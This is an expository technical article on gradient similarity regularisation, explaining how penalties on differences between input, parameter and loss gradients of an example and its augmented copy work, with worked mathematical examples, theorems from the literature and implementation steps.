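# Gradient similarity regularisation: training a model to treat an input and its augmentation alike

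## What is compared when the gradients of an input and its augmentation are matched?

Gradient similarity regularisation is a family of methods for training neural networks. Each method computes some gradient of the model on a training example and on an altered copy of it, then adds a penalty to the training loss when the two gradients differ. The penalty is meant to make the model arrive at its outputs for both in the same way, which is a stricter requirement than giving the same output. No paper seems to have coined the name for this kind of penalty, and the methods that fit the description were developed separately, under other names and with different gradients.

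Augmentation produces the altered copy by changing a training input (for example, by adding noise, cropping, flipping or paraphrasing) in a way the designer assumes will leave the correct label unchanged. The original and its altered copies are views of one example. A mirrored photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so one label serves both views. The assumption can fail, since a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9. Some augmentations routinely used on ordinary photographs also have no clinical meaning in medical scans, according to the survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025).

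The simplest way to use augmentation is to add the extra views to the training set and train the model to predict the right label for each. Consistency regularisation adds a loss term that penalises the model for treating two views of one example differently, usually by comparing its outputs. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) surveys models that label every pixel of an image. In GTR, one of the simplest methods it covers, the loss term is the absolute difference between the predictions on two randomly restyled versions of an image. FixMatch, a method for learning from partly labelled data, uses a confident prediction on a lightly altered image as the label for a heavily altered version of the same image, so it can learn from unlabelled images.

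A model can label every view of an image correctly and still give the views different outputs, so output agreement is a separate training goal. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, measured robustness and invariance separately. Robustness is accuracy under the worst of several transformations. The invariance score, from 0 to 100, measures how often an image's nearest neighbours, judged by the model's outputs, are transformed copies of it. On handwritten digits with altered contrast, plain augmentation gave 95.4% robustness and an invariance score of 37.5. Adding a penalty on the squared difference between the two views' logits (the class scores before conversion to probabilities) raised these to 97.4% and 41.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with fine texture removed,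 the same penalty raised robustness from 76.5% to 79.4% and invariance from 94.1 to 100, but clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) fell from 86.3% to 82.0%.

### The same answer from different features

Gradient matching is motivated by the concern that matching outputs are too weak a test of whether a model treats two inputs alike. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) notes that "a same output might be obtained for different reasons."

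A function of two features is enough to show the problem. Let

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2),$$

and let the original input be (1, 0.9). An augmentation dims the first feature, which gives (0.8, 0.9). The outputs are 1 and 0.9, so a squared-difference penalty on the outputs comes to just 0.01. But on the original the function returns the first feature and ignores the second, while on the augmented copy it does the reverse. The input gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to the input, picks this up at once: it is (1, 0) on the original and (0, 1) on the copy. The cosine of the angle between them is 0, the value for two directions with nothing in common. (The cosine runs from 1 for the same direction to -1 for opposite directions, and it is the usual measure of gradient similarity.)

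The difference affects the model's output on nearby inputs. Adding 0.05 to the second feature of both views leaves the output on the original at 1 but raises the output on the copy to 0.95.

The example also shows that the measure can be very sensitive to small changes in the input. The inputs (0.91, 0.9) and (0.89, 0.9) are almost identical and give outputs of 0.91 and 0.9, yet their input gradients again have cosine 0, because the output depends only on the first feature at one input and only on the second at the other. A gradient describes a function only very close to a point. At (0.91, 0.9), the gradient is zero for the second feature, even though a slightly larger second feature would determine the output.

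### The general objective

Write $x$ for the original input, $\tilde{x}$ for the augmented copy, $y$ for their shared label, $\theta$ for the model's weights and $\ell$ for the task loss. Let $G$ stand for whichever gradient a method compares. The general objective is then

$$\min_\theta \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(\theta; x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell(\theta; \tilde{x}, y) + \lambda \, D\big(G(x),\, B\,G(\tilde{x})\big).$$

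The first two terms train the model to give the right answer on both views. $D$ is a distance between gradients, such as one minus their cosine or their squared difference, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the task. With $\lambda = 0$, only plain augmentation remains. Ordinary consistency regularisation has the same form but uses a different quantity in the last term. *DAIR Data Augmented Invariant Regularization*, for instance, compares the losses on the two views.

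$B$ is the back-transformation, which maps the gradient of the augmented input back to the original's coordinates. If the augmentation mirrors the image, the dog's ear moves from left to right, and the gradient on the ear should move with it. Comparing the two gradients pixel by pixel without flipping one back would penalise the model even when the gradient had moved correctly.

The chain rule gives the exact form for input gradients. Suppose the augmentation is linear, $\tilde{x} = Tx$, and the model is perfectly invariant to it, so that $f(Tx) = f(x)$ for every $x$. Differentiating both sides gives

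$$T^\top \nabla f(\tilde{x}) = \nabla f(x),$$

so $B$ should be $T^\top$, which for a flip is the flip itself. Colour inversion is a stranger case. It replaces each pixel value $x$ by $1 - x$, and Wang and colleagues include it among their contrast changes. The same calculation gives $\nabla f(\tilde{x}) = -\nabla f(x)$. A model that handles an image and its negative identically has input gradients that point in exactly opposite directions, with a raw cosine of -1, and a penalty without the back-transformation would punish it as hard as possible for being right.

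Published versions differ in detail. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an objective of this form for attribution maps, with the task loss computed on the original image only. It also applies the transformation to the original image's map instead of undoing it on the transformed image's map.

### What each gradient measures

$G$ can be any of three gradients or an attribution map, which scores each part of an input by its estimated contribution to the output.

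| Object | Derivative | What it measures | Depends on the label? | Needs back-transformation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Output or loss, with respect to the input | How the result would change if the input changed slightly | Only if it is a gradient of the loss | Yes, if the augmentation moves or rescales the input |
| Parameter gradient of the output | Output, with respect to the weights | How the output would change if the weights changed slightly | No | No |
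| Parameter gradient of the loss | Loss, with respect to the weights | The direction of the training update | Yes | No |
| Attribution map | Varies with the method | The estimated contribution of each part of the input | Only if the method explains the labelled class | Yes, if the augmentation moves parts of the input |

The input gradient is the one in the max example. It has one entry for each input value, so for an image it can itself serve as a crude picture of which pixels the result is sensitive to. "The result" needs pinning down, though. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, distinguish gradients of the logits, of the class probabilities and of the loss. For the standard classification loss (cross-entropy), they show that

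$$\nabla_x \ell = J^\top (p - y),$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the correct label, coded as a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. The factor $p - y$ is the model's error. On an example that the model already classifies with near certainty this factor is close to zero, so the loss has a tiny input gradient even where the logits are steep.

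The parameter gradient of the output answers a question about learning: if training nudged the output on one view, how far would the output on the other view move? Charpiat and colleagues derive it in two steps. The smallest change in the weights that raises $f(x)$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ is

$$\delta\theta = \varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_\theta f(x)}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2}.$$

To first order, that same change moves the output on the other view by

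$$\varepsilon \, \frac{\nabla_\theta f(\tilde{x}) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x)}{\|\nabla_\theta f(x)\|^2}.$$

If the fraction is near 1, training cannot easily shift one output without shifting the other, and in that sense the network hardly distinguishes the two inputs. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients makes the measure symmetric and gives the cosine of the angle between them. Charpiat and colleagues propose subtracting this cosine from the loss for any two inputs known to be similar, including augmented copies. This is the closest match in the literature to the plain meaning of "gradient similarity regularisation", although they call the quantity input similarity.

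In a simple network, where each weight serves only one connection, each entry of this gradient is the activation entering the weight multiplied by the effect that the neuron it feeds has on the network's output. Comparing gradients therefore also compares the intermediate computation, which an output penalty does not. Because the same weights process both views, the gradients can be compared without a back-transformation, even for paraphrases, where the words of one sentence have no fixed counterparts in the other.

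Two inputs can have the same input gradient but orthogonal parameter gradients. In the linear model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the input gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$ everywhere, so any two inputs have an input-gradient cosine of 1. The parameter gradient is the input itself, $(x_1, x_2)$, so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a parameter-gradient cosine of 0. An experiment that matches one kind of gradient is therefore not evidence about the other.

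The parameter gradient of the loss also depends on the label. For a squared-error loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(f - y)^2$, it equals $(f - y)\,\nabla_\theta f$, the error multiplied by the output's parameter gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, $f = wx$, with $w = 1$, the two views are 1 and 0.9, and the label is 0.95. The output gradients are 1 and 0.9, with cosine 1. But the model overshoots on the first view and undershoots on the second, so the loss gradients are 0.05 and -0.045, with cosine -1. This is gradient conflict, where a small step that lowers one loss raises the other, and it occurs here even though the model processes both views in exactly the same way.

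Charpiat and colleagues avoid the loss for a related reason. They argue that once a network has converged on noisy labels, the remaining errors point in random directions, which makes a similarity based on the loss noisy too. But training follows the loss gradient, so that gradient is the natural choice for checking whether two views move the weights in the same direction.

Attribution maps overlap with input gradients but are not identical to them. Grad-CAM, the best-known map in this line of work, combines the activations of a convolutional layer, using gradients of a class score as weights. Those gradients are taken at a hidden layer, so a Grad-CAM map is neither an input gradient nor a parameter gradient. Jiao and colleagues warn that such maps only imperfectly reflect the evidence a model uses, and that two maps can agree while the predictions rest on different parts of the image. Their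 method replaces gradient maps with a search for a small set of image regions that supports the model's prediction when the rest of the image is hidden. It then trains the model to select the corresponding regions in the transformed image.

### Small gradients and matching gradients

The idea of putting a gradient into the loss dates from 1991. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced double backpropagation, which adds to the usual training error a term built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The term is meant to keep small changes in the input from changing the output. "Double backpropagation" now also means differentiating through a gradient computation in general, which every penalty in the family relies on. In *Tangent Prop*, Simard, Victorri and colleagues (1991) trained a network on how its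 outputs should change only along distortions that the designer chooses, such as small translations, rotations and changes of scale. According to Varga and colleagues, Drucker and Le Cun had to work out their gradients by hand, and later researchers independently rediscovered the basic idea several times.

Neither of the 1991 methods compares two gradients. Double backpropagation penalises the size of one gradient at one input, as does much of the later work called "gradient regularisation". For example, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalised large input gradients to protect classifiers against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes designed to cause errors. They suggest that the resulting models predict for "qualitatively different (and perhaps better) reasons", but this suggestion concerns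 small gradients and does not carry over to matched ones.

Gradient agreement and gradient size are independent. The function $f = 100\,x_1$ has the input gradient (100, 0) everywhere, so its gradients agree perfectly on any two views, but their squared size is 10,000. If the max function is scaled down by a factor of 100, its input gradients on the two views become (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01), which are tiny, but their cosine is still 0. How well a matching penalty separates agreement from size depends on the choice of $D$. The same scaling reduces the squared difference between the max function's gradients from 2 to 0.0002, so training can lower a squared-difference penalty partly by flattening the model. Scaling doesn't change the cosine, so flattening the model in this way doesn't lower a cosine penalty.

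Tangent Prop stands closer to gradient matching, and for small augmentations one can write down the relation. Let $e$ be the direction in which a slight rotation, say, moves the pixels. Then

$$f(x + \varepsilon e) - f(x) \approx \varepsilon \, \nabla_x f(x) \cdot e,$$

so pushing the derivative along $e$ to zero amounts to ordinary output consistency for a very small rotation. Charpiat and colleagues describe the counterpart one level up. They penalise the rate at which the parameter gradient of the output changes along $e$, which is the limit of

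$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\big\|\nabla_\theta f(x) - \nabla_\theta f(x + \varepsilon e)\big\|^2$$

as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The gradients may be as large as they like, provided they vary little in the chosen directions. They advise against this version for image translations, because pixel intensities vary too irregularly for a local derivative to represent a shift.

"Gradient similarity" can also refer to comparisons that involve no augmentation. *Gradient Similarity* (2018) uses the term for the inner product between the loss's parameter gradients at a test input and at a training example, which helps detect adversarial inputs. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) uses it for a comparison between the gradients of two models, to study whether an attack built on one will also fool the other.

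## Do similar gradients imply similar decisions?

With input gradients alone, they do not. Let a model compute

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2$$

and choose a class by the sign of the result. Its input gradient is (1, -1) everywhere, so the gradients at any two inputs have a cosine of 1. But the output is 1 at (2, 1) and -1 at (1, 2), which puts these two inputs in opposite classes. Suppose the augmentation lowers the first feature by 1 and raises the second by 1, so that it turns (2, 1) into (1, 2). A penalty on the difference between the two input gradients is then already zero, and training on it would leave the mistake alone.

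The trouble is that a gradient describes slopes, and two functions can have the same slopes at different heights. To see what does follow from matching, write

$$h(x) = f(Tx) - f(x)$$

for the gap between the output on the augmented copy $Tx$ and the output on the original. If the gradient of $h$ is zero throughout a connected region, then $h$ is constant there. Along a straight line from $a$ to $b$ inside the region, the mean value theorem gives

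$$h(b) - h(a) = \nabla h(c) \cdot (b - a)$$

for some point $c$ on the line, and the right-hand side is zero. A chain of such lines links any two points of the region. So one input at which the two outputs match fixes the gap at zero for the whole region. In the example, the gap is -2 at every input. No amount of gradient matching would remove it, but training the outputs to match at any one input would remove it everywhere.

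This is more than output matching can offer by itself, since an output penalty constrains the gap only at the inputs where training measures it. The catch is that the argument needs a zero gradient throughout the region, and training checks gradients only at sampled points too. Let $t$ measure position along a line through input space, and suppose that the gap along this line is

$$h(t) = 1 - \cos(2\pi t).$$

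The gap and its slope are both zero at every whole number. If the training examples are at whole numbers, the outputs and gradients agree on all of them, but the gap is 2 halfway between neighbouring examples.

What the penalty does achieve at a sampled point is a flatter gap around it. For a small displacement $\delta$,

$$h(x + \delta) \approx h(x) + \nabla h(x) \cdot \delta.$$

Output matching pushes the first term towards zero, and gradient matching does the same to the second. The remainder grows with the square of the distance, at a rate that depends on the model's curvature.

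In practice gradients match only approximately, and small mismatches add up over distance. If the outputs match at one input and the gradient of $h$ has length at most 0.01 along the straight line to another, the gap between the outputs at the second input is at most 0.01 times the distance between the two inputs. Colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 values, so if each value lies between 0 and 1, two images can be about 55 apart. The upper bound on the gap is then about 0.55, and a gap that large could easily change a decision.

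A cosine penalty doesn't guarantee even this much, because it ignores the lengths of the gradients. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$ and let the augmentation double both features. The gradient of the output with respect to the original input is (1, 1) for the original and (2, 2) for the augmented copy. The cosine between these gradients is 1 everywhere, but the gap between the two outputs is $x_1 + x_2$, which varies from input to input and has no upper limit.

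### Moving the gradient back

The gradient of the gap is not simply the difference between the gradients at the two views. For a linear $T$, the chain rule brings in the back-transformation $T^\top$:

$$\nabla h(x) = T^\top \nabla f(Tx) - \nabla f(x).$$

For a perfectly invariant model the two terms are equal.

The product $f = x_1 x_2$ shows what happens without the back-transformation. Swapping the coordinates never changes a product, so the model is perfectly invariant to the swap. At (1, 3) its gradient is (3, 1), and at the swapped input (3, 1) its gradient is (1, 3). The raw cosine is

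$$\frac{3 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 3}{10} = 0.6,$$

so a penalty on the raw gradients would try to change a model that needs no change. Swapping the entries of the second gradient back gives (3, 1), and the cosine becomes 1.

The swap also turns (2, 1) into (1, 2), as the shift in the first example did. But for $f = x_1 - x_2$, swapping back turns the gradient (1, -1) into (-1, 1), and the cosine falls to -1. The same two inputs, with the same raw gradients, get the best possible cosine if the augmentation is a shift and the worst if it is a swap. A penalty with the correct back-transformation would penalise the mistake in the second case.

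For a swap or a flip, gradients that match everywhere are enough on their own to make the outputs equal. Suppose the gap is a constant $c$, so that $f(Tx) - f(x) = c$ for every input $x$. Applying $T$ twice restores the input, so replacing $x$ with $Tx$ gives $f(x) - f(Tx) = c$. Adding the two equations gives $0 = 2c$, so $c = 0$. Repeating a shift never restores the input, which is why the shift could leave a gap of -2.

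In the other direction, *Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (2020) gives the rule that an invariant function's gradient at $Tx$ is the inverse transpose of $T$ times its gradient at $x$. For flips, rotations and other linear maps that preserve distances, the inverse transpose is $T$ itself. *Representing and Learning Functions Invariant Under Crystallographic Groups* (2023) proves that in this case the gradient transforms exactly as the input does, and that shifts leave the gradient unchanged. *All Paths All at Once* (2026) applies the same rule in chemistry, to a learned function of atomic positions that is invariant to rotations of the whole system.

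The rule uses the transpose of the augmentation, not its inverse, and the difference matters for changes of contrast. For example, the ratio $f = x_1 / x_2$ stays the same when both features are halved. Its gradient is (1, -2) at (2, 1) and (2, -4) at the halved input (1, 0.5). Multiplying the second gradient by $T^\top$ halves it to (1, -2), which matches the first. Multiplying by the inverse doubles it to (4, -8). The cosine is still 1, but a squared-difference penalty would penalise the model even though it is invariant.

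The rule also has an awkward consequence for crops and masks. If the augmentation blacks out part of an image, $T$ sets those pixels to zero and $T^\top$ does the same to the corresponding entries of the gradient, so exact invariance requires the gradient on the original to be zero there too. If a model's output never depends on whether the left third is missing, for every possible image, the model cannot be using the left third of any image. A strong penalty with random crops would therefore discourage the model from using anything that some crop removes, including the object itself when it is near an edge.

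Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, extend this reasoning to attribution maps. If a model recognises an abnormal heartbeat wherever it falls in a recording, the map of the important moments should shift along with the recording. They score an attribution method by transforming the original input's map, taking its cosine with the transformed input's map, and averaging over many transformations. Some methods fail this test, including Gradient SHAP, which computes attributions by comparing an input with reference inputs. In one example, an invariant model gave exactly the same probability for a picture of a T-shirt before and after a transformation, but the Gradient SHAP map changed. The chain rule holds for the gradient itself but may not hold for a map that combines gradients with other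 quantities. A mismatch between two such maps may therefore come from the attribution method rather than the model.

### Which output to differentiate

A classifier has several outputs, and matching the gradients of its logits turns out to be unsafe. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, explain why. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

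$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so no probability changes at any input. But the input gradient of every logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function. A model can therefore assign the same probabilities to all views and still have logit gradients that differ arbitrarily between them.

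The opposite case is more worrying for training. Suppose a two-class model has logits $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and 0. At the views (1, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.9), the first logit's gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have cosine 0. Adding $10(x_1 + x_2)$ to both logits changes these gradients to (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 220/221, or about 0.995. This nearly eliminates the penalty without changing the model's decisions or probabilities.

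A squared-difference penalty has the same weakness. A model can subtract each input's largest logit from all of its logits, as softmax code commonly does to avoid numerical overflow, without changing the probabilities. On every correctly classified input, the correct class then has a logit of 0 and a gradient of zero, so the gradients of that logit match exactly on any two views that the model classifies correctly. Gradient descent may not find such a solution, but the classification loss doesn't penalise it.

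Logit gradients in ordinary trained networks tend to look meaningful, which needs explaining if they are so loosely tied to the decisions. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also act as an implicit model of what images of each class look like, and that the gradients reflect this model. To test this, they trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with penalties designed to bring the implicit model closer to the real images or push it further away. The version pushed away classified more accurately than the version brought closer, at 74.87% against 72.20%, though the network without either penalty reached 78.01%. But the version pushed away also had the noisiest gradients, and these were worse at identifying pixels the classifier could do without, so the quality of the gradients did not track accuracy. None of these penalties compared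 two views, so the experiment is evidence about what logit gradients measure, not about whether matching them helps.

Differentiating after the softmax avoids the problem, because the softmax cancels $g$. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two models can have the same probabilities and probability gradients near an input but very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in this way. The gradient of the loss does not depend on $g$ either, for the same reason. The gradient of the difference between two logits, such as the correct class's logit minus another class's, is also unaffected, because $g$ is in both logits and cancels when they are subtracted.

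Of these, the difference between logits looks like the best choice for a matching penalty. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the loss gradient almost vanishes on examples that the model classifies confidently, so noise can easily dominate it. The gradient of a logit difference isn't scaled by the prediction error, so it doesn't shrink in this way.

Neither choice removes a more general weakness of input gradients. Two models can make nearly identical predictions but have very different input gradients, unless something keeps the models smooth. For example, adding $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, that is at most 0.001 for the loss and as much as 10 for its slope. Adding the same term to a logit difference would change its gradient just as much.

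### When parameter gradients match

The parameter gradient of the output carries more information about the decision than the input gradient does, because one can reconstruct the output from it. Charpiat and colleagues start from the influence kernel, the fraction given earlier that measures how far a nudge to one view's output moves the other's. A value of 0.9 means a weight change that raises $f(x)$ by 0.01 also raises $f(\tilde{x})$ by about 0.009. The influence of $x$ on $\tilde{x}$ can differ from that of $\tilde{x}$ on $x$. In the linear model $f = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, the parameter gradient is the input itself, so (1, 0) has an influence of 0.9 on (0.9, 0.1), while (0.9, 0.1) has an influence of 0.9/0.82, or about 1.10, on (1, 0). The cosine of the two gradients, written $k$ from here on, is 0.994 in either order. For a model with several outputs, the influence becomes a matrix, since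 a nudge to one output can move all the others. Charpiat and colleagues normalise this matrix and average its diagonal to get the similarity of the two inputs.

Their central theorem is that equal parameter gradients imply equal outputs:

$$\nabla_\theta f(x) = \nabla_\theta f(\tilde{x}) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; f(x) = f(\tilde{x}).$$

The proof needs only the last layer. Suppose that layer computes

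$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i \, a_i(x) + b,$$

where the $a_i$ are the activations that enter it. The derivative of the output with respect to $w_i$ is $a_i(x)$, so the activations are themselves entries of the gradient. If the two gradients are equal, the last layer receives the same activations from both views, and it must return the same output. Input gradients contain no such record of the activations, which is why the first counterexample could get past them.

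The theorem assumes a single real-valued output and a last layer that shares no weights with the rest of the network. The last layer may end in a standard activation function. With a sigmoid, for instance, the derivative with respect to the bias $b$ is the sigmoid's slope, and dividing the other derivatives by that slope recovers the activations. A ReLU replaces negative values by zero, so its slope there is zero and the division fails. Charpiat and colleagues observe that both outputs must then be zero anyway, but this holds only because a ReLU is flat at only one output value. A final unit that clips its output to the range from 0 to 1 is flat at both ends, so it could return 0 on one view and 1 on the other while the parameter gradient is zero on both.

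A penalty based on the cosine compares only the directions of the gradients, so the theorem needs an extra condition, a bias term, to cover it. In a linear model without a bias, the inputs $x$ and $2x$ have parallel parameter gradients and a cosine of 1, but the output for $2x$ is twice the output for $x$. Adding a bias $b$ rules this out because the derivative with respect to $b$ is 1 for every input, so two parallel gradients must also have the same length. A cosine of 1 guarantees equal outputs if there is a bias in the last layer, or in at least one other neuron that affects the output and has no activation function after it.

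For $x_1 - x_2$ with a bias added, the parameter gradients at (2, 1) and (1, 2) are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1). Their cosine is 5/6, or about 0.83, so they differ, whereas the input gradients at these points are identical. But a cosine of 0.83 might be taken as strong agreement, even though the two decisions are opposite.

Since training will not bring the cosine to exactly 1, the useful result is the one for values close to it. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine $k$ lie a distance of $\sqrt{2 - 2k}$ apart. Charpiat and colleagues show that, under mild conditions such as bounded inputs, the output can change by at most a constant $C$ times this distance:

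$$|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})| \le \sqrt{2}\, C \sqrt{1 - k}.$$

A cosine of 0.98 limits the gap between the outputs to $0.2C$, and a cosine of 0.995 limits it to $0.1C$. To halve the limit, the difference between the cosine and 1 must shrink by a factor of four. If the model decides by the sign of its output, it is guaranteed to make the same decision on the original and the augmented copy whenever its output on the original is further from zero than this limit.

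The tightness of this guarantee depends on $C$, which varies between networks. For a linear last layer, the proof's $C$ depends on the length of the last layer's weight vector, the length of the whole parameter gradient and a term that grows with the last layer's activations. For the pair (2, 1) and (1, 2), $C$ is about 12.5, so the upper bound on the gap is 7.2, while the actual gap is 2. Even in this three-parameter model, guaranteeing a gap below 1 at that value of $C$ would require a cosine above 0.9968. $C$ can also change during training, so a penalty could raise the cosine without tightening the guarantee if $C$ grows too.

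The same cosine can also mean different things in different networks. Charpiat and colleagues trained networks in three rounds to align maps of buildings with satellite photographs, correcting the maps after each round. In the second network, the image patches they examined were more similar to all other patches than in the first or third. They suspect that training had not fully converged in that round, which would shift every similarity by the same amount. If so, a cosine of 0.9 may reflect how training ended as much as how similar the two inputs are.

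### Matching the whole computation

Charpiat and colleagues prove that, in a network without shared weights, two inputs with exactly equal parameter gradients also have equal values for every "useful" activation, meaning every intermediate value whose change would affect the output. This is probably the closest any result comes to the goal of these methods, which is for a model to decide both cases in the same way.

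Requiring identical gradients is also extremely strict, perhaps too strict for augmentation. The first layer's weights multiply the pixels, so the same argument applies to them, and both views must have the same value at every pixel that affects the output. A photograph and its mirror image differ at most of their pixels, so a fully connected network could give them identical parameter gradients only if its output did not depend on any pixel that the flip changed.

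Convolutional networks relax this condition because they apply the same weights at every position in the image, so each entry of the parameter gradient sums contributions from all positions. Two views can therefore have matching gradients even if their features are in different places, which suits an augmentation that shifts an object across the image. However, equal gradients no longer imply equal activations in the first layer. They imply only equal averages of those activations over the image, with each activation weighted by its effect on the output.

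Charpiat and colleagues also added a similarity term to the training loss of a small convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and compared 60 runs with the term to 60 without. Validation accuracy rose faster very early in training with the term. Three other architectures gave similar results, including a deeper network and one with residual connections. On CIFAR-10, with a larger VGG-type network, the benefit was negligible.

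Charpiat and colleagues report no experiment on augmented copies, so their results give only weak evidence about augmentation. Their networks learned to treat different examples of the same class as similar, such as two handwritten 3s or two photographs of dogs. They think this explains the poor result on CIFAR-10, where images within a class vary a great deal. Two views of one photograph usually have far more in common than photographs of two different dogs, so that result doesn't rule out a benefit from training a network to treat augmented copies as similar.

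The term they used also differs from the cosine in the theorem. Standard software returns the summed gradient of a small batch more readily than the gradient of each example, so they compared the average gradients of two batches. These averages can agree even when the gradients of individual pairs do not. The MNIST result also concerns the speed of early learning, measured in batches processed rather than computing time, so it is not evidence that the finished model makes more consistent decisions.

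### A training step on one view

The parameter gradient of the loss supports a different kind of prediction, about what the next training step will do. A step of size $\eta$ on the original view alone changes the weights by $-\eta \, \nabla_\theta \ell(x)$, where $\ell(x)$ is short for the loss on that view. To first order, the loss on the other view then changes by

$$\Delta \ell(\tilde{x}) \approx -\eta \; \nabla_\theta \ell(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}).$$

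Learning from one view also lowers the loss on the other if the inner product of their gradients is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative.

We can check the formula on the one-weight model from the discussion of loss gradients, where the loss gradients on the two views were 0.05 and -0.045. For a step of size 0.1 on the first view, the formula predicts a rise of 0.000225 in the second view's loss. Computing the new loss directly gives a rise of 0.000235. The difference comes from the terms that the first-order formula leaves out, which grow with the square of the step size.

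The formula contains an inner product rather than a cosine, so the lengths of the gradients matter as well as the angle between them. Once the model fits one view almost perfectly, that view's loss gradient is close to zero, and a further step on it barely changes the other view's loss, even if the cosine is 1.

For a squared-error loss, the inner product splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_\theta \ell(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{x}) = \big(f(x) - y\big)\big(f(\tilde{x}) - y\big) \; \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(\tilde{x}).$$

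The output gradients determine how strongly the two outputs move together, and the errors determine whether that movement helps. In the one-weight example, the errors have opposite signs, so moving the outputs together causes the conflict.

The gradients for two views can have a positive inner product even when the model puts the views in opposite classes. The model $x_1 - x_2$ with a bias is again an example. Its outputs on (2, 1) and (1, 2) are 1 and -1, so if the label is 2 for both, the errors are -1 and -3. The inner product of the output gradients is 5, so that of the loss gradients is 15. A step of size 0.01 on the first view lowers the loss on the second from 4.5 to about 4.35. But it moves the second output only from -1 to -0.95, so the model still puts the two views in opposite classes.

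## How is the penalty computed, and what does it cost?

Every gradient penalty relies on double backpropagation, which standard software now carries out automatically. One training step with an input-gradient penalty goes as follows:

1. Draw an augmentation and apply it to the training input $x$, which gives the second view $\tilde{x}$.
2. Run the model on both views and compute the task loss on each.
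3. For each view, differentiate one chosen number, such as the difference between two logits, with respect to the input. Keep the computation graph, which is the software's record of how it obtained the gradient.
4. Apply the back-transformation to the gradient of $\tilde{x}$.
5. Compute the distance $D$ between the two gradients.
6. Multiply $D$ by the weight $\lambda$ and add it to the task loss.
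7. Differentiate the total with respect to the model's weights and update them.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. If the software discards the computation graph, it treats both gradients as constants, and the penalty raises the reported loss but has no effect on the weights.

*A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) describes step 7 as ordinary backpropagation through a network of twice the depth. The first half is the forward pass, and the second half is the backward pass from step 3. Every weight appears in both halves, so its update has two parts. One comes from the weight's direct role in the gradient, and the other from its effect on the activations, which determine the slope of each activation function.

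For parameter gradients, step 3 differentiates with respect to the weights, and step 4 is not needed. The main difference is that parameter gradients are much larger. The input gradient for a small colour photograph has 3,072 entries, while the parameter gradient for the residual network that Varga and colleagues trained on such photographs has about 2.5 million.

### Squared distance or cosine

A model can lower a squared-distance penalty by shrinking both gradients, which a cosine penalty does not reward. This is the central argument of *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* by Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023), who wanted attribution maps that an attacker could not change by altering an image imperceptibly. Their method compares the input gradient of the correct class's logit on an image with the same gradient on a copy with random noise added. It needs no back-transformation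 because adding noise does not move pixels.

Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 0.1 shrinks the distance tenfold, yet a map drawn from the gradients would look the same once rescaled for display. The classification loss partly discourages this shrinking, since smaller logits mean less confident predictions, but it doesn't prevent it.

Earlier defences had penalised the size of the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the logit $g$ with respect to the input. Joo and colleagues prove that, for a small step of length $\varepsilon$ in a direction $d$,

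$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \cos) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon \, \|H(x)\| + O(\varepsilon^2)}{\|\nabla g(x + \varepsilon d)\|}.$$

Scaling the network down shrinks the numerator and the denominator together, so a small Hessian does not guarantee aligned gradients. In a two-layer example, two nearby inputs had gradients that were close in distance but had a very low cosine similarity, mainly because both gradients were short.

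The cosine has the opposite problem. If $u$ and $v$ are the two gradients and $\varphi$ is the angle between them, the derivative of the cosine with respect to $u$ has length

$$\frac{\sin\varphi}{\|u\|}.$$

The derivative of the cosine penalty with respect to one of the gradients has length 1 when the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and length 1,000 when they are (0.001, 0) and (0, 0.001). The penalty therefore has the strongest effect where the gradients are smallest and noise matters most. For the squared distance, the derivative's length instead falls from 2.83 to 0.00283. The cosine is undefined when a gradient is exactly zero, so the code needs a small constant in the denominator.

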